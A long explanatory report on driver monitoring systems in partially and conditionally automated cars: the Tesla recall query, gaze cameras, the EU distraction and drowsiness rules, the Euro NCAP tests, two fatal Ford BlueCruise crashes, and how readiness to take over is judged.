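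NHTSA doubted that this was enough and opened a recall query, RQ24-009, in April 2024. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported one concern, that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. It classed five of them as inadvertent steering overrides, in which the driver's pull on the wheel cancelled the automated steering but left the cruise control running. The same wheel movement is used to show that a hand is there and to override the steering, so a driver who means only to do the first can switch off the automated steering by accident.

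NHTSA also reported in the letter that its test centre had compared cars with and without the update in preliminary tests. With the cabin camera covered, the centre found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update did little to speed up the hand check itself, and that any earlier warning depended on the camera.

Tesla has since installed the remedy in nearly 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220 by January 2026), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the software works, which NHTSA opened the query to find out.

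### A comparison with cameras

In an example with invented figures, two cars are travelling at 105 km/h, and both drivers take their hands off the wheel and look down at a phone. The first car uses a hand sensor and waits 60 seconds before its first alert. The second tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and waits 10 seconds. The second driver gets an alert 50 seconds sooner, and a car at that speed travels almost 1.5 kilometres in that time.

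That gap comes entirely from the waiting times, which are adjustable. If the first car kept to the UN limit of 15 seconds, the gap would shrink to five seconds. But no setting would let a steering-wheel system detect that a driver holding the wheel is looking at a phone.

### Why hands-free systems use cameras

Hand contact with the wheel doesn't show that the driver is watching the road. The NTSB had reached this conclusion after the Williston crash, when it asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing the driver's engagement. By 2020 all but Tesla had officially responded. Carmakers also had a commercial reason to change, because a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel needs another test of attention. The NTSB cites the 2018 Cadillac CT6, whose Super Cruise system tracked the driver's head position with a small infrared camera on the steering column.

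European rules took longer to allow for this. The 2018 text of UN Regulation 79 defined a category of system that keeps the car in its lane for extended periods without further confirmation from the driver, but excluded it until regulators had written specific provisions. Those provisions came later, in Regulation 171. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records a proposal by Germany, the Netherlands and the UK to make hands-free systems meet an amended version of Regulation 171, which added requirements for hands-free driving.

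A hands-free design gives up a signal that does not depend on the camera. Unless the car keeps a sensor in the wheel, a covered lens or strong glare can leave it with no check on the driver. The driver's hands are also free to hold something else and have farther to move in an emergency, although this does not establish that keeping hands on the wheel improves the response. The driver also loses the feel of the steering. At Mountain View, Autopilot turned the wheel by 5.6 degrees as it moved out of the lane. A driver looking at a phone might have felt that movement, but only with a hand on the wheel.

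## Camera monitoring of gaze and distraction warnings

Hands-free Level 2 systems use a camera to check where the driver is looking. The EU requires a distraction warning based on the same kind of check in every new vehicle, whether or not it has driver assistance. But a camera estimates where the eyes are pointing, and a driver can look at something without taking it in.

### From camera image to warning

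Suppose a driver looks down at a phone. A typical system turns the camera's images into a warning in these steps:

1. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face while a small camera films it. The driver cannot see the light, so the system works at night without dazzling anyone, and many sunglasses let the light through.
2. Software finds the face in each image and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids and the tip of the nose.
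3. The software fits a three-dimensional model of a head to these landmarks to work out the head pose, which is the direction the face is pointing.
4. From the position of the pupils, it estimates how far the eyes have turned relative to the head. Head pose and eye direction together give the gaze vector, a line from the driver's eyes into the cabin.
5. It compares this line with a stored map of the cabin to find the zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the touchscreen or the driver's lap.
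6. If the zone does not count as the road, a timer runs. Looking back at the road resets it.
7. When the timer reaches its limit, the car shows a symbol and adds a sound or a vibration.

An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the dashboard is 75 cm from the driver's eyes, a gaze error of 5 degrees moves the end of the line by about 6.5 cm, which can be enough to confuse the top of the instrument cluster with the bottom of the windscreen. The fifth step also doesn't account for objects in the way. A phone held up in front of the windscreen is not on the map, so the software extends the line through it to the windscreen, and the timer never starts.

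### Head-led and eye-led glances

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety stars, tests for the two main ways people look away from the road. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines an "owl" movement as one in which the head turns and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, the eyes move while the face keeps pointing forward.

Lizard glances are harder to detect because so little of the face moves. In an adult, turning the head by 15 degrees moves the tip of the nose by roughly 3 cm, while turning only the eyes by 15 degrees moves the pupils by about 3 mm. Reflections on glasses can hide a movement that small. Looking down also lowers the upper eyelids, so a glance at the lap can look like the eyes closing.

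A system that can no longer track the eyes can fall back on head pose, but it will then miss every lizard glance. Euro NCAP classes such a system as degraded. Lizard glances are also faster. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows the test driver up to 0.48 seconds to complete an owl movement but only 0.16 seconds, or four video frames, for a lizard movement.

### The two-second limit

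A common rule of thumb is that no single glance away from the road should last more than two seconds. NHTSA recommends this maximum in its 2013 guidelines for designing in-car electronic devices. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in that time.

The best-known evidence comes from a US study that filmed the drivers of 100 cars for about a year. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) compared the moments around crashes and near-crashes with ordinary driving. When drivers had looked away for more than two seconds in total within a window of about six seconds, their risk was at least twice as high as in normal driving. Two glances of 1.5 seconds within that window would therefore count, even though each is within the guideline. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites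 later research indicating that the pattern of glances over a longer period reveals disengagement more accurately than the length of any one glance.

Monitors generally wait longer than two seconds before they warn, because a longer limit, like a hand sensor's grace period, reduces false alarms.

### The EU's distraction warning

The EU has required an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) system in new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590.

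The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into three areas:

- Area 1 covers the roof and everything inside the vehicle more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 covers whatever remains that is more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, such as the driver's lap.

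Only a gaze into Area 3 has to trigger a warning. If the dashboard is 75 cm away, the 30-degree line meets it 43 cm below eye level, so a touchscreen mounted above that line is outside Area 3, as is a phone held up against the windscreen. Carmakers are allowed to extend Area 3 into the other two areas.

At 50 km/h or above, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of gaze into Area 3. Below that speed, down to 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers may add up to 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, which are conditions they have declared to reduce the system's performance. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration.

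In the lane-closure example, the car must start braking 12.9 seconds after the cones come into range. If the driver looks down at the moment the cones come into range, the warning comes 3.5 seconds later and leaves 9.4 seconds to look up and brake. If a lorry hides the cones until they are 240 metres away, 3 seconds remain, or 1.5 seconds in a non-nominal situation. These timings are far better than the UN timings for hand detection, under which the first sound could come after the collision.

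But these figures apply only to one continuous look downwards. The timer must ignore brief interruptions, such as a flicker in the image processing. The carmaker sets the longest interruption to ignore, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. At that minimum, a driver could repeatedly look down for 3 seconds and up for 0.2 seconds, spending 94% of the journey looking down, and the rules would not require a warning.

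In its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 13.7.2023* (2023), the Commission limited the first version to long visual distraction. It explains that drivers and seating positions vary widely and that the technology was still immature, so it set requirements that were "realistic and attainable". It plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, after work on intermittent glances and on distraction that is not visual, such as being lost in thought. WP.29, the UNECE forum that writes international vehicle rules, was also considering a draft UN regulation on ADDW in March 2026.

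### When the required warning is off

Drivers can switch off the ADDW warning, the whole system or both, depending on what the carmaker offers. Anything switched off turns on again when the car next starts.

A second exemption, more important for the human fallback, allows ADDW to switch itself off while a Level 2 system is steering and controlling the speed, provided that this system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The same applies when an automated system takes over the whole driving task. ADDW must switch back on as soon as the other system stops.

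The reason is that at Level 3 the driver may look away, so a constant distraction warning would make no sense, and at Level 2 two monitors with different timers could confuse the driver. But the annexes do not define "appropriate". The 3.5-second limit therefore protects people mainly when they drive without assistance. During assisted driving, when the safety argument depends on the driver noticing what the car has missed, a different monitor may check the driver, using its own zones and time limits.

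### How regulators test ADDW

Before approving a vehicle, the testing body carries out a spot check with as few as one test driver. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. The driver looks at points in up to 14 zones of the cabin, from the left knee to the infotainment display, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The system misses a point if it gives no warning within the time limit plus half a second.

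If the system misses a test point, the driver gets up to two re-tests and must do something different each time. The Commission allows this because interpreting human behaviour always involves some uncertainty. A point fails only if the system also misses it in both re-tests, and a single failed point fails the vehicle.

The spot check is better at finding blind spots than at measuring sensitivity. Suppose a system detects each long glance with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance of three misses in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so over 28 measurements (14 zones at two speeds) the system has about an 80% chance of passing, even though it misses one long glance in five. Real misses are less random than this, and a system that never detects a look at the glove box would fail.

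The carmaker must also submit its own evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, showing that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. The spot check counts missed distractions but not false alarms. The only rule on false alarms is that the design should minimise them under real driving conditions.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Carmakers can sell a car without earning Euro NCAP's points, but many want a high star rating, so Euro NCAP can ask for more than the law does. Under version 1.2 of its protocol, published in July 2026, a car can earn 30 points for driver engagement. Monitoring accounts for 25 of them, and the other 5 are for controls that drivers can use without looking away for long. Of the 25, 10 cover states such as drowsiness and sleep. The remaining 15 are for distraction, in three equal parts:

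- Long distraction is a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds.
- Short distraction is a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count ends only when the driver looks at the road for long enough to take in the situation fully. Carmakers may propose another way of detecting the same behaviour.
- Phone use is a series of glances at a phone. Half of the points are for phones in low positions, such as on the lap or a knee. The "advanced" half includes a phone held near the top of the steering wheel, in front of the instrument cluster or in view of the windscreen.

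Euro NCAP's tests cover both owl movements, in which the driver mainly turns their head, and lizard movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Long distraction also includes leaning over to reach into the passenger footwell. To earn the points for a movement type, a monitor must detect glances to every location listed for that type. A warning alone earns part of the score, because Euro NCAP also rewards changes in how the car responds. A warning earns nothing for glances at the mirrors or instruments, which are part of driving.

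To score any points, a monitor must work for drivers aged from 16–18 up to 80, from small women to tall men, with every skin tone and with eye openings from 6 to 12 mm. It must also work in light from bright daylight to near darkness, and with clear glasses, a face mask, or a short or long beard. Dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the wheel may stop it from working, but the car must then notify the driver within ten seconds.

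Euro NCAP's procedure is like the EU's in that the carmaker supplies a dossier and a laboratory checks samples from it. Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the claimed gaze locations, excluding those that are part of driving. The test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Testers also drive on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while they are looking ahead. Euro NCAP may withhold points from a feature that seriously annoys drivers.

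| | EU legal minimum | Euro NCAP distraction points |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 seconds from 20 km/h |
| Repeated short glances | No requirement | 10 seconds within 30 seconds, or an accepted alternative |
| Phone held in front of the windscreen | Outside the default zone | Part of the advanced phone test |
| Test driver | No glasses, hat, mask or facial hair by default | Wears a random accessory |
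| Switching off | Allowed until the next start | Allowed until the next start, but not with one short press |

Euro NCAP's rules have a gap too. If a car also adjusts its safety systems when the driver is distracted, the carmaker may let the driver acknowledge the first distraction warning and then suppress later ones until the next journey.

### Monitoring during assisted driving

Euro NCAP grades Level 2 systems separately from the star rating. The *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP gives one score out of 100 for how well the car assists and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower of the two counts:

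*assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement).*

A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60. Better steering does not raise that score unless the carmaker also improves engagement. This rule is sensible because drivers supervise a better system less.

Monitoring makes up 25 of the 100 engagement points. Five are for detecting hands on the wheel, and a system that relies only on steering torque cannot earn them. The other 20 are for visual distraction. A car can earn bonus points towards those 20 by locking the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. To get any of the 20 points, the car must end assisted driving within ten seconds if the monitor stops working.

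A car that offers assisted driving, even as an option, must earn at least half of the monitoring points in this test to score any monitoring points in its star rating. It must also earn half of the points for "driving collaboration", which measures how smoothly the system lets the driver steer against it. This partly closes the gap in EU law, because the monitor used during assisted driving now affects the car's rating. But half is not a demanding threshold, since a car that cannot recognise phone use could still pass with full marks for long distraction, short distraction and hand detection (17 of 25 points).

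Euro NCAP also lets carmakers delay the long-distraction warning during assisted driving, for example from 3 to 4.5 seconds. The delay must depend on the driving situation, and the normal limit must apply in at least one situation where engagement is critical, such as complex traffic. A driver can therefore look away for longer before being warned when the car is assisting than when it is not. This is reasonable if the assistance lowers the risk of a long glance, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond to a hazard that the car cannot detect.

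### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night in the United States, eight days apart. Both crashes were fatal, and in each case neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

Ford designed the cars' adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 105 km/h (65 mph), because a false detection could make the car brake suddenly. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react in conditions like these. Both cars were travelling faster than 105 km/h, so avoiding a stopped vehicle depended almost entirely on the driver.

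A camera on the steering column monitored the driver's gaze. The system counted the driver as watching the road only when they looked at the windscreen, and it gave the first alert after they had looked elsewhere for 5 seconds. If the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alerts, the car braked. The 5-second timer normally reset whenever the system detected a look at the windscreen, even one of only 0.2 seconds.

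In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver. The monitor had recorded where the Ford driver was looking in the last five seconds:

| Order | Touchscreen | Then windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Second | 1.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Third | 1.0 second | 0.2 seconds |

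Each of the driver's looks at the touchscreen was within the two-second guideline, and each look at the windscreen was long enough to reset the timer. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It concluded that he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation.

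In Philadelphia on 3 March, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 117 km/h through a work zone with a 72 km/h limit hit a stopped car and pushed it into another. The drivers of both stopped cars died. BlueCruise's driver monitor recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash, with high confidence. But an image from the monitor's camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB attributed the crash to impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. The monitor was not designed to detect impairment.

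NTSB investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When their test driver looked at a phone resting on top of the wheel, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera on the steering column faced the driver and could not detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. More precise gaze tracking would not have corrected the error, because the phone and the road lay in the same direction.

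In both cases the monitor classified the driver as attentive when the driver was not ready, so condition 1 failed. The San Antonio failure came from a design choice about the timer, which software can change. The Philadelphia failure is harder to fix because the system must recognise either the phone itself or a gaze pattern that indicates phone use.

The European rules did not apply to these American cars. Had they applied, ADDW's limits would not have required a warning for the final glances in San Antonio, which were all far shorter than 3.5 seconds. They could have required earlier warnings for the two long looks that triggered Ford's alerts, if those looks were into Area 3. The repeated glances in San Antonio, totaling 14 to 20 seconds in 30, would have exceeded the threshold in Euro NCAP's test, provided the driver had not looked up for long enough to end the count. The Philadelphia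 phone position was outside ADDW's default zone but resembles one in Euro NCAP's advanced phone test.

In its final report of 31 March 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitor in new vehicles to detect accumulated short glances and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. It also asked NHTSA to require monitors that minimise disengagement and misuse in all new cars with Level 2 systems, for which the United States has no performance standard. The NTSB can only recommend such changes, but NHTSA can order recalls. NHTSA opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto, and later escalated it, according to Carscoops.

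## Detecting drowsiness, sleep and unresponsiveness

A gaze timer can catch a driver looking at a phone, but it can miss a drowsy driver, who may be looking straight at the road. Warnings also do less for drowsiness than for distraction. A distracted driver can recover at once by looking up, whereas Euro NCAP treats drowsiness as something a driver cannot reverse without time to recover away from the wheel.

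Estimates of how many crashes fatigue causes vary widely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) lists fatigue as a factor in 10–25% of road crashes in the EU. British police recorded it in only 3.3% of fatal collisions. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) considers the British figure almost certainly too low, because investigators struggle to establish fatigue after a crash.

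### Four states

Drowsiness builds up slowly. A microsleep is a brief episode of sleep that interrupts it, and longer sleep may follow. An unresponsive driver may be fast asleep, or may have fallen ill suddenly with their eyes still open. Euro NCAP gives each state its own criterion:

| State | Euro NCAP's criterion | Distance covered in that time at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | A sleepiness rating above 7 out of 9, or an equivalent measure | Not applicable |
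| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1–2 seconds | 25–50 metres |
| Asleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 75 metres |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or gaze not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 150 metres with eyes closed |

The two tests for an unresponsive driver take about the same time. A distraction warning normally comes after 3 to 4 seconds of looking away, and a driver who never looks back counts as unresponsive after 6 to 7 seconds in total. Carmakers may also use other signs to identify an unresponsive driver sooner.

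In the lane-closure example, the car must start braking 12.9 seconds after the cones come into range at 400 metres. If the driver's eyes close just as the cones come into range, a monitor using these criteria reports sleep with 9.9 seconds to spare and an unresponsive driver with 6.9 seconds to spare. If a lorry hides the cones until they are 240 metres away, and the driver's eyes close at that point, the margins shrink to 3.5 and 0.5 seconds. A camera can therefore detect sleep quickly enough for some hazards, but detecting drowsiness before the driver falls asleep would give the car more notice.

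Each of the four states is worth 2 points in Euro NCAP's rating. For drowsiness, microsleep and sleep, a warning earns half a point, and the other 1.5 points depend on the car changing its behaviour, for example by braking earlier. Suggesting nearby rest areas on the navigation screen counts as a drowsiness warning, but warnings for microsleep and sleep must seem more urgent.

### Signs in the steering

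Carmakers first looked for drowsiness in the way the car moves. An alert driver constantly makes small steering corrections, while a drowsy driver makes fewer of them, lets the car drift and then corrects with a large, fast movement. The car also weaves more within its lane.

A typical system counts steering reversals or measures how much the car's position in the lane varies. It compares the result with a threshold, which it may adjust to the driver's usual style early in the trip. The method needs little new hardware because electronic stability control already uses a steering-angle sensor.

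Deans and colleagues describe two early drowsiness detection systems. Volvo's Driver Alert Control, launched in 2007, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position between the lane markings, so it needed markings the camera could see. Mercedes-Benz's Attention Assist, from 2009, analysed steering movements and more than 70 other parameters, including crosswinds, the smoothness of the road and how often the driver used the switches. It needed the wind and road data because a gust or a rough surface can make an alert driver steer like a sleepy one.

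This method infers the driver's condition indirectly, from the driving. It typically works only above city speeds, because the constant turning and braking in city traffic would hide the pattern.

### Signs in the eyelids

The direct method measures the eyes with a camera. Sleepy people blink more slowly and their eyelids droop, so the system measures how long each blink lasts. It may also calculate PERCLOS, the percentage of eyelid closure, which is usually the share of time the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil.

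If a driver blinks 20 times a minute and the eyes are at least 80% closed for 0.15 seconds each time, they are that far closed for 3 seconds in 60, a PERCLOS of 5%. If each closure lasts 0.45 seconds instead, PERCLOS rises to 15%. A single two-second microsleep would add only about 3 percentage points, so PERCLOS is suited to tracking slow changes, and the system needs a separate timer to detect long closures.

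The best-known support for the measure comes from *PERCLOS* (Dinges and Grace, 1998), written for the US Federal Highway Administration. Dinges and Grace kept volunteers awake and tested them for lapses, meaning very slow or missing responses on a reaction-time test. PERCLOS tracked the lapses more closely than the other drowsiness measures they compared.

Euro NCAP's range of eye openings is 6 to 12 mm, so an eye that is 80% closed is still open by 1.2 to 2.4 mm, and a camera system that used a fixed threshold in millimetres would misjudge many drivers. Rear View Safety's RVS-350, an add-on unit that Deans and colleagues reviewed, normally sounds an alarm after two seconds of closed eyes, but waits four to seven seconds if the driver had just been talking or moving a lot. Its maker warns that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the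 eyebrows.

Deans and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 review by Albadawi and colleagues, rate camera-based drowsiness detection as highly accurate and vehicle-based detection as low in accuracy. They expect a combination of the two to be the most robust.

### When the car does the steering

Steering-based drowsiness detection loses its signal during assisted driving. In a Level 2 car, software makes the small steering corrections that keep the car in its lane. If the driver falls asleep, the corrections continue and the car doesn't weave, so the data may look like those of an unusually alert driver. For this reason, Prendez and colleagues judged steering input unsuitable as a sign of drowsiness in Level 2 cars in their 2024 technology review for NHTSA, which Deans and colleagues summarise.

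Carmakers developed steering-based drowsiness detection for drivers who steer themselves. It stops working when the car takes over the steering, which is also when the safety argument starts to depend on the driver as a fallback. A hands-on system can still measure the torque the driver applies to the wheel, but an occasional light touch contains little information about sleepiness.

At Level 3, the car can still check the driver's eyelids, posture and responses, although gaze direction is no longer a useful test of fitness. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, will not engage unless its camera can detect the driver's head and both eyes. According to Deans and colleagues, extremely dark glasses, polarising glasses and lenses that block infrared light can make it unavailable.

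### The EU's drowsiness warning

EU law has required a driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) system in new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2024. Vehicles that cannot exceed 70 km/h are exempt. The system must work at least on multi-lane divided roads with visible lane markings, between 65 and 130 km/h.

The regulation defines drowsiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At 7 they are sleepy but make no effort to stay awake, and at 8 they make some effort. The system must warn the driver at 8 and may do so at 7.

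DDAW must analyse how the vehicle is driven, and the regulation recommends using steering or lane position. Carmakers can add other measurements, and Deans and colleagues read the regulation as open to camera-based systems too. The regulation does not mention assisted driving, but it lets carmakers define situations in which DDAW switches itself off. A car could therefore comply with a steering-based system that provides no useful check while the car steers.

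Carmakers test the system themselves, as follows:

1. At least 10 people who did not help develop the system drive in a simulator or on a road. Each must produce at least one correct warning or one miss.
2. Once they begin to feel sleepy, they rate themselves on the KSS about every five minutes.
3. A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is 7 or higher. The rest of that drive then no longer counts.
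4. A rise to 8 or 9 without a warning counts as a miss. If the next rating falls back to 7, the carmaker records a correct silence instead. If it falls below 7, the carmaker discards the drive because the ratings seem unreliable.
5. Each person's sensitivity is the number of correct warnings divided by correct warnings plus misses.

The system passes if the average sensitivity is above 40%, or above 35% in a test on an open road. Alternatively, it passes if a lower bound on sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) calculate the bound as

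*average sensitivity − 1.645 × standard deviation between participants.*

If sensitivity follows a bell curve, about 95% of drivers have a sensitivity above this bound.

### A system that passes

In this invented simulator test, ten people each have two drowsy episodes:

| Participants | Correct warnings each | Misses each | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| C, D, E, F and G | 1 | 1 | 50% |
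| H, I and J | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The average is (2 × 100 + 5 × 50 + 3 × 0) / 10, or 45%, so the system passes. It missed 11 of the 20 episodes and never warned three of the ten drivers.

This unevenness makes the system fail the lower-bound criterion. Its standard deviation is 35 percentage points, so the bound is 45 − 1.645 × 35, or about −13%, far below the required 20%. The Commission prefers carmakers to use the bound because it favours systems that work equally well for everyone, but they only have to meet one of the two criteria. However, a system with low average sensitivity can still pass on the bound. If it detected exactly one episode in four for every participant, its standard deviation would be zero and its bound would be 25%.

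Ten people is also a small sample. If each contributes one episode and the system's true sensitivity is 30%, it still has about a 15% chance of passing by detecting at least five of the ten.

### Why 40% is a low requirement

The Commission gives the same reason as for the distraction warning, that the technology is immature, and adds that drowsiness is measured indirectly and affects people differently. A low requirement is a reasonable way to get a basic warning into every new car. But for a design that relies on the driver as a fallback, the lack of a warning from such a system is weak evidence that the driver is awake enough to help.

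The scoring also makes 40% easier to reach, because a warning at a rating of 7 counts as a success but a missing warning at 7 never counts as a miss. It is reasonable to reward early warnings because they are useful, but the result is then not simply the share of drivers at level 8 whom the system detects.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. It defines counts of false alarms and correct silences but uses neither in the pass criteria. A system that sounded every five minutes from the start of the journey would score 100%, but it should still fail approval, because the carmaker must design the system to minimise errors and document a link between drowsiness and the behaviour that triggers the alarm. Even so, two systems with very different false alarm rates can both pass, and drivers are more likely to silence the one that interrupts them more often.

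Drivers may silence the warnings but not switch off the system itself. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the regulation gives silenced warnings as an example of when DDAW deactivates automatically. The warnings and the system normally come back on when the driver next starts the car.

The timing requirements are also loose. The system may take up to five minutes to begin monitoring, and the test excludes results from an initial learning phase of up to 30 minutes. If a carmaker uses a measure that is read more often than every five minutes, the system has ten minutes from the last reading below the threshold before the lack of a warning counts as a miss, and a car at 90 km/h covers 15 kilometres in that time.

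An independent testing body reviews the carmaker's evidence and runs at least one test the carmaker has proposed. The system passes if it gives a warning, and the testing body may repeat a failed test up to twice. The Commission chose this arrangement because no programmable machine can reproduce a drowsy person. The test checks whether a certain driving pattern sets off the warning, but doesn't measure how often sleepy drivers produce that pattern.

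Other regulators have adopted the same approach. In India, the testing agency ICAT (2026) describes the 40% minimum as a baseline while everyone involved is still learning. The new UN Regulation No. 182 also builds on the EU text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* records 35 votes in favour and none against at a UN session in March 2026. Work on a better test had already begun. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists an Australian paper from October 2025 on opportunities to improve the regulation.

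### Evidence on accuracy

Few independent figures show how well these systems work in traffic. Deans and colleagues compared five add-on systems and found no independent performance data for them or any others. Seeing Machines, which makes one of the five, claims a 93% reduction in fatigue-related events in fleets that use it. The company does not explain how it calculated this figure, which reflects more than the sensor because its analysts also review each event and can notify the driver's employer. Industry interviewees told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had improved greatly in the previous two to three years, but some of the interviewees sell such systems.

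Euro NCAP requires carmakers to report how often their systems correctly detect each state. Its protocol sets no minimum rate for drowsiness.

A sensitivity figure also depends on how drowsiness was measured. *Subjective sleepiness, simulated driving performance and blink duration* (Ingre et al., 2006) describes an experiment in which ten shift workers drove a simulator for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night shift. The drivers rated themselves on the KSS every five minutes, as in the EU test. Higher ratings went with longer blinks and more lane weaving, but drivers who gave the same rating differed widely. The KSS therefore tracks sleepiness reasonably well on average but is a poor guide to how a particular person will drive. It also cannot time individual lapses, because each rating covers five minutes and a microsleep lasts a second or two.

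The EU test sets no minimum time awake for test drivers. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that people who stay up a few hours past their bedtime are barely impaired and cannot judge their impairment with the KSS. Optalert, which has a commercial interest in stricter tests, wants test drivers to stay awake much longer because driving tasks usually reveal a higher risk only after about 24 hours without sleep.

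Carmakers may replace the KSS with brain-wave recordings, PERCLOS or video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if they can show that the threshold matches the KSS. Testing a camera system against PERCLOS could be partly circular, because both would rely on measurements of the eyelids. Such a test would not reveal drivers whose eyelids look normal but whose reactions have slowed.

### Alcohol and drugs

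Drivers can also be unfit without being sleepy, like the alcohol-impaired driver in the Philadelphia crash. Euro NCAP now offers 2 points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs, but has no detailed requirements for the warning. This impairment is harder than fatigue to detect by comparing drivers with their own normal behaviour, because fatigue typically builds up during a journey, whereas a drunk driver may be drunk from the start. Euro NCAP allows a learning period of up to ten minutes, and a system that uses it to learn the driver's normal behaviour could treat drunk driving as normal.

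EU law also provides for a standard interface that makes it easier to install an alcohol interlock, which stops the car from starting if the driver fails a breath test (EUR-Lex). Euro NCAP gives no impairment points for the interface.

The United States has a more ambitious mandate. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers without any action on their part, and then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for information in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking in January 2024, but missed the first deadline for a final rule that November. Carmakers will have two to three years to comply once the rule is final. The Act allows a car either to measure blood alcohol or to judge impairment from the driver's performance. Steering would be a poor basis for that judgment during assisted driving,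 because it would mostly reflect the car's software.

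## The gap between observed state and readiness

A driver can be sober, awake and looking at the road and still fail to take over. Readiness depends on several simpler conditions, and a car can check some of them much more easily than others.

### From presence to readiness

The table lists these conditions in order, with a driver who meets each one but not the next.

| Condition | Meaning | A driver who gets this far and no further |
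|---|---|---|
| Present | Sits in the driver's seat | Is asleep at the wheel |
| Awake | Is conscious and can react | Is typing a message |
| Attentive | Looks at the road and follows what happens there | Watches the road from a seat pushed too far back to reach the pedals |
| Available | Can get back to the controls and resume driving in time | Sees the cones, holds the wheel and waits for the car to brake |
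| Ready | Would take over successfully in the time available | |

A seat sensor can detect presence, eyelid measurements indicate wakefulness fairly well, and a gaze camera shows where the driver is looking, which is only part of attention. Availability and readiness depend on what the driver would do if they had to intervene, which can't be measured just by observing them.

The order suits Level 2. At Level 3, a driver reading an email is inattentive but can still be available if they have enough time to put the phone down and make sense of the traffic.

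### Two ways to define availability

UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to check continuously whether the driver is available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of signs are use of a control that only the driver operates, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. If the driver is unavailable by this standard, or the car can no longer monitor two signs, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

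Gaze direction is not among the examples, which makes sense when the driver is allowed to look away. But someone absorbed in a film also blinks and shifts in the seat. The test mainly establishes that the driver is present and awake, and does not measure how long they would need to take over. The result can also be out of date. A driver who stretches, blinks and then falls asleep could count as available for almost 30 more seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels almost 750 metres. Carmakers may choose a shorter period.

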